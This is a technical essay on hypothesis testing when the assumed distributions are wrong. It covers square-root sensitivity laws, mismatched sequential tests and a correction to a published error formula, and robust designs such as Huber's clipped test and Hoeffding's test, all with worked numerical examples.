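At r = 0.01, the law predicts that the type I exponent falls by √(0.01 × 2.27) ≈ 0.151, and it actually falls by 0.132. The type II exponent falls less, to 0.227, so the type I exponent determines the worst-case rate for the average error. The law is a good approximation at r = 0.001, usable at 0.01 and badly wrong at 0.05, where it predicts an exponent close to zero. The exact exponent reaches zero only at r ≈ 0.252, when the ball touches the boundary.

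### What an infinite slope means

Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas conclude that the likelihood ratio test is "very sensitive to mismatch" because the derivative of √r is infinite at r = 0. The slope is infinite because r measures mismatch in relative entropy, which is quadratic in small changes of probability. √r is therefore proportional to the changes themselves, and the loss is linear in them. In the example, raising the probability of a one from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers the exponent by about 0.034. This loss is far larger than the relative entropy of the mismatch, which is about 0.0005, but only about 3.4 times the change in probability.

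Any quantity that responds linearly to changes in probability has the same infinite slope at r = 0. For example, the largest probability of a one in the ball is about 0.1 + √(0.18r). The infinite slope alone is therefore not evidence that likelihood ratio tests are unusually fragile.

Small errors in the assumed distributions still matter, because the loss is at first proportional to the change in probability. The loss is also in an exponent, so its effect on the error probability grows with the sample size. If P0 is Bern(0.148) instead of Bern(0.1), the type I error with 20 observations rises from 0.000060 to 0.0012, a factor of about 20. With 100 observations it rises from 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ to only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but that is a factor of about 600,000. A small mismatch therefore affects the accuracy of predicted error rates much more than it affects the test's decisions.

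### A harder problem or a wrong test

The worst-case loss comes partly from using the wrong test and partly from facing a harder problem. Suppose both true distributions are the worst ones in balls of radius 0.01, namely Bern(0.148) and Bern(0.740). The average error of the mismatched test then has exponent 0.215, while a test designed for the true pair reaches only 0.221. Knowing the true distributions would therefore recover only about 0.006 of the total loss of 0.132.

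A short calculation that is not in the paper shows how far this holds in general. Start at threshold zero and let L0 and L1 be the first-order losses in the two exponents from any small mismatch. Raising γ̂ by a small amount g adds λg to the type I exponent and subtracts (1 − λ)g from the type II exponent. If g = L0 − L1, both exponents become

C − (1 − λ)L0 − λL1

where C is the Chernoff information of the assumed pair. Differentiating the formula for Chernoff information gives the same expression for the true pair. To first order, then, a mismatched test with an adjusted threshold is as good as the best possible test.

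The remaining loss comes from the wrong statistic and is quadratic in the changes of probability, so it is proportional to r instead of √r. A wrong statistic is therefore a serious problem mainly when the mismatch is large, whereas a wrong threshold can matter even when the mismatch is small. For example, the test that ignores the correlation between two Gaussian measurements loses most of the achievable exponent when the true correlation is 0.9, but when the correlation is 0.1, it has an exponent of 0.125 out of an achievable 0.126.

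### Where the law does not apply

Theorem 3 applies in the limit of small r, but many realistic mismatches are not small. For example, the true distribution Bern(0.3) from the previous section lies at r ≈ 0.116, where the square-root law gives a negative exponent, although the exact value is 0.032.

The theorem also requires both assumed distributions to give every symbol a positive probability. Suppose P̂0 gives some symbol probability zero, P̂1 gives it a positive probability, and the symbol makes up 1% of the data under the true P0. A single occurrence makes the assumed likelihood ratio infinite, and the test chooses P1 whatever the other observations are. The type I error is then at least 18% with 20 observations and 63% with 100. Yet if P0 gives every other symbol 0.99 times its probability under P̂0, D(P̂0‖P0) is only −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01. The divergence is an average over P̂0, so it gives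 no weight to symbols that have zero probability under P̂0.

The same problem can arise with continuous data even when no assumed density is zero. Suppose a test is designed for Gaussian data with variance 1 and mean 0 under the first hypothesis or mean 1 under the second, and chooses the second when the sample average exceeds 0.5. If a faulty sensor returns the value 60 in 1% of cases, the average under the first hypothesis converges to 0.6 and the type I error tends to one. The relative entropy is again about 0.01. A rarer fault with a larger value has the same effect, so the worst-case exponent is zero for every positive radius and the square-root law fails.

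Exponents are a crude guide for short samples. At r = 0.01 and n = 20, the exact worst-case exponent E gives exp(−nE) = 0.013, about eleven times the actual type I error of 0.0012.

In practice the user must also find a value for r. If P̂0 is the empirical distribution of m observations from P0, with k possible symbols, D(P̂0‖P0) is on average about (k − 1)/(2m) for large m. A radius of 0.01 therefore corresponds to about 50 binary observations, and halving the loss requires four times as many. For large k, the worst case over a ball of this radius overstates the likely loss, because the ball includes distributions whose errors combine to do the most harm. Random estimation errors partly cancel, so the typical change in the exponent is smaller than the worst case by a factor of about √(k − 1), and the change can be an improvement. These estimates don't apply if the observations come from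 a different population, because the sample then contains no information about how far away the true distribution is.

### Decoders with a slightly wrong channel model

Decoding a radio signal is a similar problem with many hypotheses. The transmitter sends one of many codewords through a noisy channel, which turns an input symbol x into an output y with probability W(y|x). The best decoder picks the codeword that makes the received sequence most probable. Mismatched decoding is the study of decoders that use another rule, such as one based on an estimated channel Ŵ. Comparing two codewords using Ŵ is a likelihood ratio test with assumed distributions.

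In *Error Exponents of Discrete Memoryless Channels Under Small Mismatch*, Patel, Molina and Guillén i Fàbregas (2024) assume that W lies in a relative entropy ball around Ŵ and average the error over randomly chosen codebooks. The exponent at transmission rate R is the maximum of E0(ρ) − ρR over ρ between 0 and 1, where the Gallager function E0(ρ) is computed from the channel and the decoder. In the worst case, E0(ρ) falls by about √(2rV), where V is the variance, under the estimated channel, of a normalised ratio that has the same role as Qλ/P̂0 in the binary test.

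In a numerical example with three inputs and three outputs, Patel and colleagues find that the approximation overestimates the exponent the decoder can guarantee in the worst case. In the Bernoulli test, it underestimates the worst-case exponent.

*Achievable Rates and Error Exponents for a Class of Mismatched Compound Channels* (Patel, Molina and Guillén i Fàbregas, 2025) extends the square-root law to the rate of reliable communication, and describes the penalty for even a small mismatch as severe. The decoder may cause little of this penalty, as one of the paper's cases shows when reduced to two symbols. If the estimated channel flips each bit with probability 0.1, then at r = 0.01 the worst channel in the paper's quadratic approximation flips bits with probability 0.142, and the achievable rate falls from 0.368 to 0.284 nats per symbol. But the decoder picks the codeword that differs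 from the received sequence in the fewest bits, which is the best rule for any flip probability below one half. Knowing the channel exactly would not change any of its decisions, so the whole loss comes from the noisier channel.

The three-symbol example in the 2025 paper supports the same conclusion. Patel and colleagues find that the worst-case rate is very close to a matched decoder's rate on the same channel, and suggest that the two are equal within numerical accuracy.

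They also show that the penalty shrinks if the user can rule out some kinds of mismatch. If the estimated channel is Gaussian with signal power half the noise power, the matched rate is 0.203 nats per symbol. At r = 0.01, the first-order loss is about 0.075 if the true channel can be anywhere in the ball, but 0.033 if it is known to add noise independent of the signal. These formulas are safer for balls defined by chi-squared distance than for relative entropy balls, which include channels with rare but arbitrarily large noise, like the faulty sensor.

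## Mismatch in sequential tests

The tests discussed so far fix the number of observations in advance. In a sequential test, the tester decides after each observation whether to stop or take another, so the test ends sooner when the evidence is clear. The statistician Abraham Wald introduced the standard version in the 1940s. Mismatch changes both how long a sequential test runs and how often it is wrong.

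### A walk between two boundaries

Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps a running total of the log ratios:

S = Σ log(P1(xi)/P0(xi))

The test chooses P1 as soon as the total S reaches an upper boundary γ1, chooses P0 as soon as S falls to a lower boundary −γ0, and otherwise takes another observation. S is a random walk that moves down on average under P0 and up under P1. A type I error occurs when P0 is true but the walk reaches the upper boundary first.

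The upper boundary controls type I errors. Every sequence that ends there is at least exp(γ1) times as probable under P1 as under P0. Summing over these sequences shows that the type I error is at most exp(−γ1), and by the same argument the type II error is at most exp(−γ0). To keep both at or below 0.1%, a user can set γ0 and γ1 to log 1000 ≈ 6.91. Wald's thresholds are almost identical for small target errors. Kharin and Chernov (2014), in *An Approach to Robustness Evaluation for Sequential Testing under Functional Distortions*, warn that the actual errors can differ significantly from these targets. One reason is that the walk usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it.

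When the boundaries are far away, the average stopping time is the distance to the correct boundary divided by the average step towards it. This is γ0/D(P0‖P1) under P0 and γ1/D(P1‖P0) under P1. For Bern(0.1) and Bern(0.8), a test with both boundaries at 6.91 needs fewer than eight observations on average under either hypothesis. A fixed-length test needs 15 to keep both errors below 0.1%.

Setting γ0 = nD(P0‖P1) and γ1 = nD(P1‖P0) makes the expected number of observations about n under both hypotheses. The type I exponent is then D(P1‖P0) and the type II exponent is D(P0‖P1), which are 1.363 and 1.146 in the example. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas note that a sequential test achieves both exponents at once, whereas a fixed-length test can achieve only one at a time, in Stein's regime. A fixed-length test that balances its errors has an exponent of 0.347 in the example.

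### Drift and stopping time

A user who has only assumed distributions, or a classifier's scores in their place, adds up log(P̂1/P̂0) instead. Let γ̂0 and γ̂1 be the boundaries, and write the drift under each hypothesis as

d0 = D(P0‖P̂1) − D(P0‖P̂0) and d1 = D(P1‖P̂0) − D(P1‖P̂1)

If d0 and d1 are both positive, the walk still tends towards the correct boundary, but at a different speed. Theorem 6 of Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas gives the expected stopping times for distant boundaries as γ̂0/d0 under P0 and γ̂1/d1 under P1. If the user assumes Bern(0.1) and Bern(0.8) but P0 is really Bern(0.3), d0 is 0.429 instead of 1.146, and the test takes about 2.7 times as long to choose P0. This delay is a sign of mismatch that a fixed-length test cannot provide, because its sample size is set in advance.

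If the drift is negative, the walk tends towards the wrong boundary. By Theorem 7, the error probability then tends to one as both boundaries move outward. For example, when the true P0 is Bern(0.45), the type I error is about 0.6 with both boundaries at 6 and 0.97 with both at 50. Requiring more evidence therefore makes a wrong decision more likely, as a larger sample does in a fixed-length test.

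Between these cases the drift can be zero, as when P0 is approximately Bern(0.420). The walk then reaches a boundary only through random fluctuation. Its expected stopping time is roughly γ̂0γ̂1/V, where V is the variance of one step, so doubling both boundaries roughly quadruples the expected time. With both boundaries at 50, the test takes about 800 observations on average, compared with about 44 when P0 is Bern(0.1).

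Even so, the test stops eventually unless every step is zero. Some fixed number of steps in the same direction is enough to cross the gap between the boundaries, and every block of that many steps has a positive probability of being such a run. The probability that the test is still running therefore falls at least exponentially with time. *Exponentially Bounded Stopping Time of Sequential Probability Ratio Tests for Composite Hypotheses* (Wijsman, 1971) proves similar results for tests with unknown parameters. For a test between two standard deviations of a normal population with unknown mean, the only exceptions are distributions that put probability one half on each of two points a particular distance apart.

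### The published error formula

Theorem 6 also gives the error probabilities. According to the theorem, the type I error shrinks as

exp(−γ̂1 D(P0‖P1)/d0)

The formula appears in the journal article and in an earlier conference paper by Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas, *Error Exponent Sensitivity of Sequential Probability Ratio Testing*. They use the formula to show that a mismatched sequential test with suitable boundaries achieves the same optimal trade-off between the two exponents as a matched one (Corollary 1). They add that these boundaries depend on the true distributions, which the user may not know.

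The formula cannot be right in general because it contains P1. As in a fixed-length test, P1 has no effect on the type I error once the assumed pair and the boundaries are set.

The mistake comes from a limit in the proof for the type II error. The proof correctly writes this error as an average under P0 of exp(−L) over the sequences for which the test chooses P0, where L is the true log-likelihood ratio in favour of P0 when the test stops. It then replaces L with its typical value, γ̂0 D(P0‖P1)/d0. But L usually varies around this value by an amount of order √γ̂0, and rare sequences with a small L contribute most to an average of exp(−L). The actual error is therefore larger than the substitution suggests.

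The proof also arrives at a type II exponent of γ̂0 D(P0‖P1)/d0, but the theorem gives γ̂0 D(P1‖P0)/d1. Both reduce to γ0 without mismatch, which may be why the discrepancy is easy to miss.

A numerical example confirms the problem. Suppose the test assumes Bern(0.1) under the null hypothesis and Bern(0.8) under the alternative, while the true distributions are P0 = Bern(0.2) and P1 = Bern(0.8). Corollary 1 gives a type I exponent of 1.440 when the expected number of observations is n under both hypotheses. The best possible exponent is D(P1‖P0) ≈ 0.832, so no test can achieve the corollary's value.

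### The exponent from Wald's identity

The correct exponent follows from a classical result, Wald's identity. The derivation and the comparisons below are not in either paper. Let

Z0(s) = Σ P0(x) (P̂1(x)/P̂0(x))^s

This function also appears in the exponents of the fixed-length test. By Wald's identity, the average of exp(sS)/Z0(s)^τ under P0 is exactly 1 at the time τ when the test stops, because each new observation multiplies this quantity by a factor whose average is 1.

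The equation Z0(s) = 1 has one solution at s = 0. Z0 is convex and its slope at zero is −d0, so if the drift d0 is positive, Z0 falls below 1 as s increases from zero. It later rises without limit, provided that some symbol with positive probability under P0 favours P̂1, so there is exactly one positive root. When s is this root, the identity implies that exp(sS) has average 1 when the test stops.

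Whenever the test chooses P1, S is at least γ̂1, so exp(sS) is at least exp(sγ̂1). Hence

type I error ≤ exp(−sγ̂1)

If no step exceeds c, the walk overshoots the boundary by at most c. By the same identity, the error is then at least exp(−s(γ̂1 + c)) times a factor close to 1. The two bounds differ only by a constant factor, so the type I exponent is exactly sγ̂1. Without mismatch, s = 1, because Z0(1) is then the sum of P1 over all symbols, which is 1. The type II exponent is γ̂0 times the corresponding root for P1, with the assumed ratio inverted.

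A test designed for a type I error of α has γ̂1 = log(1/α), so the bound on its type I error under mismatch is α^s. The table shows the effect of mismatch for α = 0.1% when P1 is Bern(0.8), as the test assumes.

| True P0 | Drift d0 | Root s | Bound on type I error | Exponent per observation | Best exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern(0.05) | 1.325 | 1.380 | 0.007% | 1.880 | 1.906 |
| Bern(0.1) | 1.146 | 1 | 0.1% | 1.363 | 1.363 |
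| Bern(0.2) | 0.787 | 0.577 | 1.9% | 0.787 | 0.832 |
| Bern(0.3) | 0.429 | 0.288 | 13.7% | 0.393 | 0.534 |

When P0 is Bern(0.2), the actual error is between about 0.5% and 1.9%, at least five times the design value. The published formula predicts an error below 0.1%.

The last two columns give the type I exponent per expected observation under P1. The boundary γ̂1 determines both the type I error and how long the test runs when P1 is true. Dividing the exponent sγ̂1 by the expected time γ̂1/d1 gives sd1, which does not depend on the boundaries, so it fairly measures what a user could achieve by moving them.

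### What new boundaries can recover

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality shows that sd1 never exceeds the best exponent. For any function f of an observation, it states that the average of f under P1 is at most

D(P1‖P0) + log Σ P0(x) exp(f(x))

Let f = s log(P̂1/P̂0). Its average under P1 is sd1, and the logarithm on the right is log Z0(s) = 0, so sd1 ≤ D(P1‖P0).

The size of the loss also has a simple form. Because Z0(s) = 1, the product R(x) = P0(x)(P̂1(x)/P̂0(x))^s is itself a probability distribution. Averaging log(R/P0) under P1 gives

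sd1 = D(P1‖P0) − D(P1‖R)

The loss is thus D(P1‖R), which is zero only if R = P1, and this requires (P̂1/P̂0)^s = P1/P0. In the check with Bern(0.2), R is about Bern(0.664) and D(P1‖R) is about 0.045, the difference between 0.832 and 0.787.

The loss vanishes only if the assumed log ratio is a positive multiple of the true one, with no constant added. A fixed-length test also allows an added constant, because changing the threshold can offset it. In a sequential test the constant accumulates at every step, so its total depends on the stopping time and no fixed boundary can cancel it. Correcting each step instead removes the loss. With a true P0 of Bern(0.2), subtracting 0.288 from each log ratio makes the steps for ones and zeros equal and opposite, as they are in the true ratio, and restores the full 0.832.

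A wrong statistic can reduce the exponent much more. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the user ignores a correlation of 0.9, the assumed steps have d0 = d1 = 0.5 and s = 1. The exponent is therefore 0.5, compared with 2.63 for a matched sequential test, and no choice of boundaries can close this gap. The stopping times and error rates both agree with the assumed model, so the user again gets no warning.

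Corollary 1 is nevertheless a good approximation for small mismatch. D(P1‖R) is quadratic in small changes of probability, while the change in the best exponent is linear. So to first order, a mismatched sequential test with suitable boundaries performs as well as the best test for the true pair.

In practice the user sets the boundaries from the assumed distributions, as γ̂0 = nD(P̂0‖P̂1) and γ̂1 = nD(P̂1‖P̂0). Theorem 8 of Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas gives a square-root law for the worst case in this setting, when each true distribution lies in a divergence ball of radius r. The expected number of observations can now exceed n, and the theorem's loss includes this excess. However, the theorem relies on the faulty error formula. For Bern(0.1) and Bern(0.8), the published type I sensitivity is about 24.7, but recalculating it with the root s gives about 28.4.

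At r = 0.01, the worst true pair is Bern(0.148) and Bern(0.740), and the type I exponent falls from 1.363 to 0.882. The best sequential test for that pair has the same exponent to three decimal places, so almost all of the loss occurs because the true distributions are harder to tell apart, as it did with a fixed number of observations.

### Outliers and trimming

A few extreme observations can cause more errors than a general shift in frequencies. Kharin and Chernov study continuous data and allow the distribution of the log ratio to differ from the assumed one by at most ε in L1 distance, the integral of the absolute difference between the two densities. They prove that type I errors are most frequent when a probability of ε/2 is moved from the lowest log ratios, which most strongly favour P0, to a single value equal to the gap between the boundaries. One observation with this value takes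 the walk past the upper boundary from any position.

The proof compares two walks driven by the same random events. If every step of one walk is at least as large as the matching step of the other, the first walk reaches the upper boundary whenever the second does. Moving probability from low values to high ones can therefore only increase the type I error.

Kharin and Chernov measure the effect of distortion by an instability coefficient, the increase in the worst-case error divided by the error without distortion. They give no numerical examples, so the figures here come from a rough calculation. Suppose a test assumes Gaussian data with variance 1 and mean 0 or 1, and has both boundaries at 6.91. If ε = 0.02, each observation has a 1% chance of forcing the wrong decision, and the type I error rises from below 0.1% to about 14%, which gives an instability coefficient above 140. Moving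 both boundaries out to 13.8, for a design error of one in a million, raises the worst-case error to about 26%, because a longer test leaves more time for an outlier to occur.

Their remedy is a trimmed sequential test, which limits the influence of each observation. It raises log ratios below a lower limit to that limit and reduces those above an upper limit to that limit. They prove that trimming never increases the L1 distance between the true and assumed distributions, and that trimming the worst distribution gives the worst case for the trimmed test.

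In the Gaussian example with the original boundaries, limits of −2 and 2 reduce the bound on the worst-case type I error to about 0.2%. The root s is then about 0.89, so moving the boundaries out lowers the error again. Without distortion, the limits reduce the drift only from 0.5 to 0.473, and decisions take about 6% longer.

Kharin and Chernov do not derive the best trimming limits. Trimming helps only if the harm comes from extreme log ratios. In the Bernoulli test with a true P0 of Bern(0.3), no step is larger than 2.08, and the errors come from ordinary observations that occur at a different frequency than under the assumed distribution.

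## Tests designed for an uncertain model

Unlike a mismatched likelihood ratio test, some tests allow for errors in the assumed distributions or do without one of them. Depending on the test, the user must still supply a neighbourhood around each assumed distribution, one exact distribution, or samples.

### Huber's clipped test

For tests with a fixed number of observations, the statistician Peter Huber derived the best limits for trimming extreme log ratios in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965). Huber assumed that the true distributions are mixtures:

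P0 = (1 − ε)P̂0 + εH0 and P1 = (1 − ε)P̂1 + εH1

The user chooses the fraction ε, while H0 and H1 can be any distributions. The mixtures allowed under each hypothesis form its contamination neighbourhood.

Huber's rule is the likelihood ratio test for the least favourable pair, meaning the two distributions, one from each neighbourhood, that are hardest to tell apart. For the test that assumes Bern(0.1) and Bern(0.8), with ε = 0.1, the probability of a one lies between 0.09 and 0.19 under the first hypothesis and between 0.72 and 0.82 under the second, so the least favourable pair is Bern(0.19) and Bern(0.72). The cut-off moves only from 42.0% to 44.4% ones. With 20 observations, both cut-offs require at least nine ones, so the robust and ordinary tests are identical.

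The design matters more when single observations can be extreme. Under the first hypothesis, contamination does the most harm where P̂1/P̂0 is large, because it produces strong false evidence for P1. The least favourable distribution Q0 adds just enough probability there to hold the ratio down to a constant c:

Q0(x) = (1 − ε)P̂0(x) where P̂1(x)/P̂0(x) < c

Q0(x) = (1 − ε)P̂1(x)/c where P̂1(x)/P̂0(x) ≥ c

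Q0 must sum to one, which determines c. A similar construction for the second hypothesis gives a lower limit. The log ratio of the least favourable pair is therefore the assumed log ratio clipped at two limits.

For Gaussian data with variance 1 and mean 0 or 1, the assumed log ratio of a reading x is x − 0.5. With ε = 0.01, the limits are −1.58 and 1.58. The table shows these limits applied to five readings, the last of which comes from a faulty sensor.

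| Reading | Log ratio | Clipped log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| −1.4 | −1.9 | −1.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 59.5 | 1.58 |
| Sum | 56.2 | −1.4 |

The faulty reading alone decides the outcome unless the test uses clipping. Clipping makes it count no more than a reading of 2.08, and the test then chooses the first hypothesis.

Huber's guarantee is that no test has a better worst case over the two neighbourhoods than the clipped test. For any value t between the clipping limits, every distribution in the first neighbourhood gives log ratios below t at least 1 − ε times the probability that P̂0 gives them, and Q0 gives them exactly that much. Large clipped log ratios, and large sums of them, are therefore most likely under Q0, so Q0 produces the most type I errors. The same argument applies to type II errors. By the Neyman–Pearson result, no other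 test does better on both errors for the least favourable pair, so no other test can have a better worst case on both. The guarantee holds for every sample size and threshold if the observations are independent.

Every reading above 2.08 has the same effect on the clipped test, so no fault in the neighbourhood harms it more than the earlier example of a sensor that returns 60 in 1% of cases. With 20 readings from that sensor, the type I error is about 0.19 for the ordinary test and 0.020 for the clipped one. If the sensor works properly, the errors are 0.013 and 0.014.

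### Relative entropy and Wasserstein neighbourhoods

*Robust Hypothesis Testing with a Relative Entropy Tolerance* (Levy, 2009) assumes a bound on the relative entropy D(P0‖P̂0) of the true distribution P0 with respect to the assumed distribution P̂0, and likewise for P1. (The divergence balls used for the square-root law take the arguments in the opposite order.) Levy's test minimises the worst-case error for a single observation, which may be a whole batch of data. Levy also assumes that the two hypotheses are mirror images and that the likelihood ratio increases with the observation.

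Huber's test limits extreme likelihood ratios, while Levy's replaces ratios near one with exactly one. Within this band, the test chooses at random, with the probability of choosing P1 rising from zero to one as the original log ratio increases. This gradual transition reduces the errors that a small distortion could cause by moving many readings just across a sharp cut-off.

The benefit can be small. In the Gaussian example with a single reading and a tolerance of 0.01 nats, the test calculated from Levy's conditions decides at random when the reading is between about 0.17 and 0.83. The worst-case error falls from 0.375 to 0.372, while the error under the assumed distributions rises from 0.309 to 0.312.

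Later work uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. In *Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, Gao and colleagues (2018) centre each neighbourhood on a set of training samples, so the user doesn't have to specify a family of distributions. They replace the exact minimax problem with a convex approximation and prove that the resulting test is nearly optimal.

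The choice of neighbourhood determines which errors the design covers. The table compares two faults in a sensor whose assumed readings are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. In one, 1% of readings scatter around 60 with variance 1. In the other, every reading is too high by 0.1. Each column gives the smallest neighbourhood that contains the fault.

| Fault | Contamination ε | Relative entropy | Wasserstein distance |
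|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of readings near 60 | 0.01 | about 18 | 0.6 |
| All readings 0.1 too high | 1 | 0.005 | 0.1 |

A contamination neighbourhood easily covers the rare outliers, but it covers the small shift only at ε = 1, where it contains every distribution. A relative entropy neighbourhood covers the shift with a very small radius but practically excludes the outliers, because the assumed density at 60 is so small. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.6 covers both faults, but balls of that radius around the distributions with means 0 and 1 overlap, and no test can separate hypotheses that share a distribution. Huber also considered neighbourhoods in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A radius of 0.04 covers both faults, and the resulting test again clips the likelihood ratio.

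### Hoeffding's test

Hoeffding's test requires P0 exactly and assumes nothing about P1. It chooses P1 when the type T of the data is far enough from P0:

D(T‖P0) ≥ γ

This is a generalised likelihood ratio test, which replaces an unknown distribution with the one that fits the data best, in this case T.

Hoeffding's test has type I exponent γ, and its type II exponent is the best that any test with this type I exponent can achieve, whatever P1 is. By Sanov's theorem, any such test must choose P0 for essentially every type closer to P0 than γ. Hoeffding's test chooses P0 only for those types, so its type II errors are essentially the ones that every such test must make.

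The drawback appears at finite sample sizes. *Universal and Composite Hypothesis Testing via Mismatched Divergence* (Unnikrishnan, Huang and colleagues, 2009) shows that when P0 is true and there are N possible symbols, the mean and variance of nD(T‖P0) both approach (N − 1)/2. Its distribution approaches that of half a chi-squared variable with N − 1 degrees of freedom. Raising the threshold corrects for the mean but not for the variance.

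This approximation also gives a better threshold than the error exponent. With 19 symbols and 40 observations, a type I error of 5% requires nγ ≈ 14.4, where the exponential estimate exp(−nγ) gives an error of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. In simulations with a uniform P0 on 20 symbols, Unnikrishnan and colleagues found that the chi-squared approximation was far more accurate than the exponential one.

### Restricting the alternatives

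A user who has some idea of how P1 might differ from P0 can reduce the variance. The relative entropy D(T‖P0) is the maximum, over all functions f, of

Σ T(x)f(x) − log Σ P0(x) exp(f(x))

Unnikrishnan and colleagues take the maximum over a smaller class of functions and call the result the mismatched divergence. The name comes from mismatched decoding, not from an error in P0, which their test still assumes is exact.

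In the simplest version, the class contains all weighted sums of d chosen functions, called features. The variance of the statistic under P0, multiplied by n², then approaches d/2 instead of (N − 1)/2. If the features are indicators for groups of symbols, the test is Hoeffding's test applied to the groups.

Unnikrishnan and colleagues tested the effect of the number of features, d, with 40 observations and 19 symbols. P0 was uniform, and P1 was the distribution of the sum of two ten-sided dice. One feature was the true log-likelihood ratio, and they chose the others at random. For a given rate of false alarms, the test detected P1 less often as d increased, and at d = 18 it was the same as Hoeffding's test. They report the results only as curves, but by a rough calculation from their approximations, the test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects P1 more than 90% of the time at d = 1 and about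 half the time at d = 18.

The simulation favours the restricted test because its features always include the right one. If the log-likelihood ratio of P1 is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the test keeps the optimal exponents. Otherwise it can miss P1 completely. Unnikrishnan and colleagues prove that the mismatched divergence depends on the data only through the average of each feature. The test therefore cannot distinguish P0 from a distribution with the same feature averages, however much the two differ otherwise.

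A variant of the test requires knowing only the averages of certain features under P0. It computes the smallest relative entropy from T to any distribution with those averages, and chooses P1 when this is at least γ. The true P0 is one of these distributions, so every type that leads to a type I error has a relative entropy to P0 of at least γ. The type I exponent is therefore at least γ, whichever of these distributions is P0. However, the test cannot detect a P1 that has the same averages. Unnikrishnan and colleagues show that this robust statistic is also a mismatched divergence, for functions of the form log(1 + Σ riψi), where the ψi are the features, shifted to have mean zero under P0, and the ri are adjustable weights.

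### Training samples in place of a distribution

Gutman's test uses training samples from both hypotheses in place of their distributions, which the user does not know. It compares the new data with the sample from P0 and chooses P0 if one distribution could plausibly have produced both. The test guarantees a stated type I error exponent for every pair of distributions, and it has the lowest type II error among tests with that guarantee. Its acceptance region is wider than that of Hoeffding's test because the sample from P0 is itself subject to chance.

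Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2024), in *Universal Neyman–Pearson classification with a partially known hypothesis*, study the case in which P0 is known and k training samples are available from P1. This might occur when normal data are plentiful and examples of the alternative are rare. Let T1 be the type of the training sample, with a small correction so that no symbol has probability zero. Their classifier chooses P1 when

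βD(T‖T1) − D(T‖P0) ≤ γ

where β lies between 0 and 1 and controls the influence of the training sample. At β = 0 this is Hoeffding's test. At β = 1 it is a likelihood ratio test with T1 in place of P1. The threshold γ depends on T1, and its value makes the decision boundary touch the edge of Hoeffding's acceptance region.

The new classifier's type I exponent equals its target E0 for any training sample. The classifier improves on Hoeffding's test in the factor that multiplies exp(−nE0). With N symbols, this factor grows like n^((N−3)/2) for Hoeffding's test but shrinks like 1/√n for the new classifier, as it does when both distributions are known. With 19 symbols, Hoeffding's factor is of order n⁸. Hoeffding's factor is larger because every point on the edge of his test's region is equally far from P0, so types near the whole edge contribute to the error. The new classifier's boundary touches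 that region at one point, and only types near that point contribute appreciably.

To achieve the best type II exponent as well, the classifier must have a ratio k/n above a lower bound that depends on the distributions, β and E0. In a numerical example with Bern(0.3) and Bern(0.4), this bound increases with β. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas also simulated three-symbol data with P0 = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and P1 = (0.35, 0.35, 0.3), using twice as many training as test observations. The classifier's type I error fell almost as fast as that of the likelihood ratio test, and faster than that of Hoeffding's test. The classifier's type II error was slightly worse for small n. These results all assume that the training samples come from the same P1 as the data it classifies.

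### Why less knowledge does not mean less fragility

Hoeffding's test uses P̂0 but not P̂1, so an error in P̂1 cannot affect it. However, it treats every departure from P̂0 as evidence for the second hypothesis, including those that occur only because P̂0 is wrong.

Suppose that P̂0 is Bern(0.2), P̂1 is Bern(0.05), and the likelihood ratio test chooses P1 when at most 10% of the observations are ones. Its type I exponent is 0.037. Hoeffding's test with the same exponent chooses P1 in those cases and also when at least about 31.5% of the observations are ones. If the true P0 is Bern(0.24), the typical fraction of ones is farther from 10% and closer to 31.5%, so the exponent of the likelihood ratio test rises to 0.065 and that of Hoeffding's test falls to 0.014.

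Theorem 4 of Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas states that any error in P̂0 lowers the type I exponent of Hoeffding's test, which is at most

γ̂ − √(2γ̂) · V(P̂0, P0)

where V is the total variation distance, or zero if this expression is negative. The proof extends the line from P̂0 through P0 until it reaches the edge of the acceptance region. This requires an edge in that direction, and there may not be one. If P̂0 is Bern(0.1) and γ̂ = 0.347, even a sequence with no ones has D(T‖P̂0) of only 0.105, so the test chooses P1 only when there are too many ones. A true P0 of Bern(0.05) then raises the exponent to 0.607, although the theorem's bound is 0.305. The theorem is safe when γ̂ is less than −log(1 − p), where p is the smallest probability in P̂0.

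The comparison with the likelihood ratio test does not depend on Theorem 4. In the square-root law for Hoeffding's test (Theorem 5), the sensitivity is

θ = max 2 Σ (Q(x) − P̂0(x))²/P̂0(x), over all Q with D(Q‖P̂0) = γ̂

The sensitivity of a likelihood ratio test with the same type I exponent has the same formula, but with Q fixed at the test's own tilted distribution. The maximum in the formula for Hoeffding's test includes that distribution, so Hoeffding's test is at least as sensitive, which is the lower bound in Proposition 2. The two sensitivities can be equal, as they are for the likelihood ratio test that assumes Bern(0.1) and Bern(0.8) at threshold zero.

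As with the likelihood ratio test, when the sample is large, a small error in P̂0 can raise the type I error far above the fixed level the test was designed for. If P̂0 is Bern(0.1) and the true P0 is Bern(0.11), Hoeffding's test designed for a 5% type I error wrongly chooses P1 about half the time at 3,600 observations.

### Choosing the neighbourhood

The case for minimax design is that its guarantee holds for every distribution in the neighbourhood, so the user doesn't need to know which one is true. The main objections are that this protection reduces performance when the assumed distributions are correct, and that someone has to choose the neighbourhood's size and shape. The table shows the protection and the loss of performance for Huber's test in the Gaussian example.

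| Contamination ε | Clipping limits | Exponent if assumptions are correct | Guaranteed exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | ±1.58 | 0.121 | 0.106 |
| 0.05 | ±0.95 | 0.112 | 0.065 |
| 0.1 | ±0.62 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

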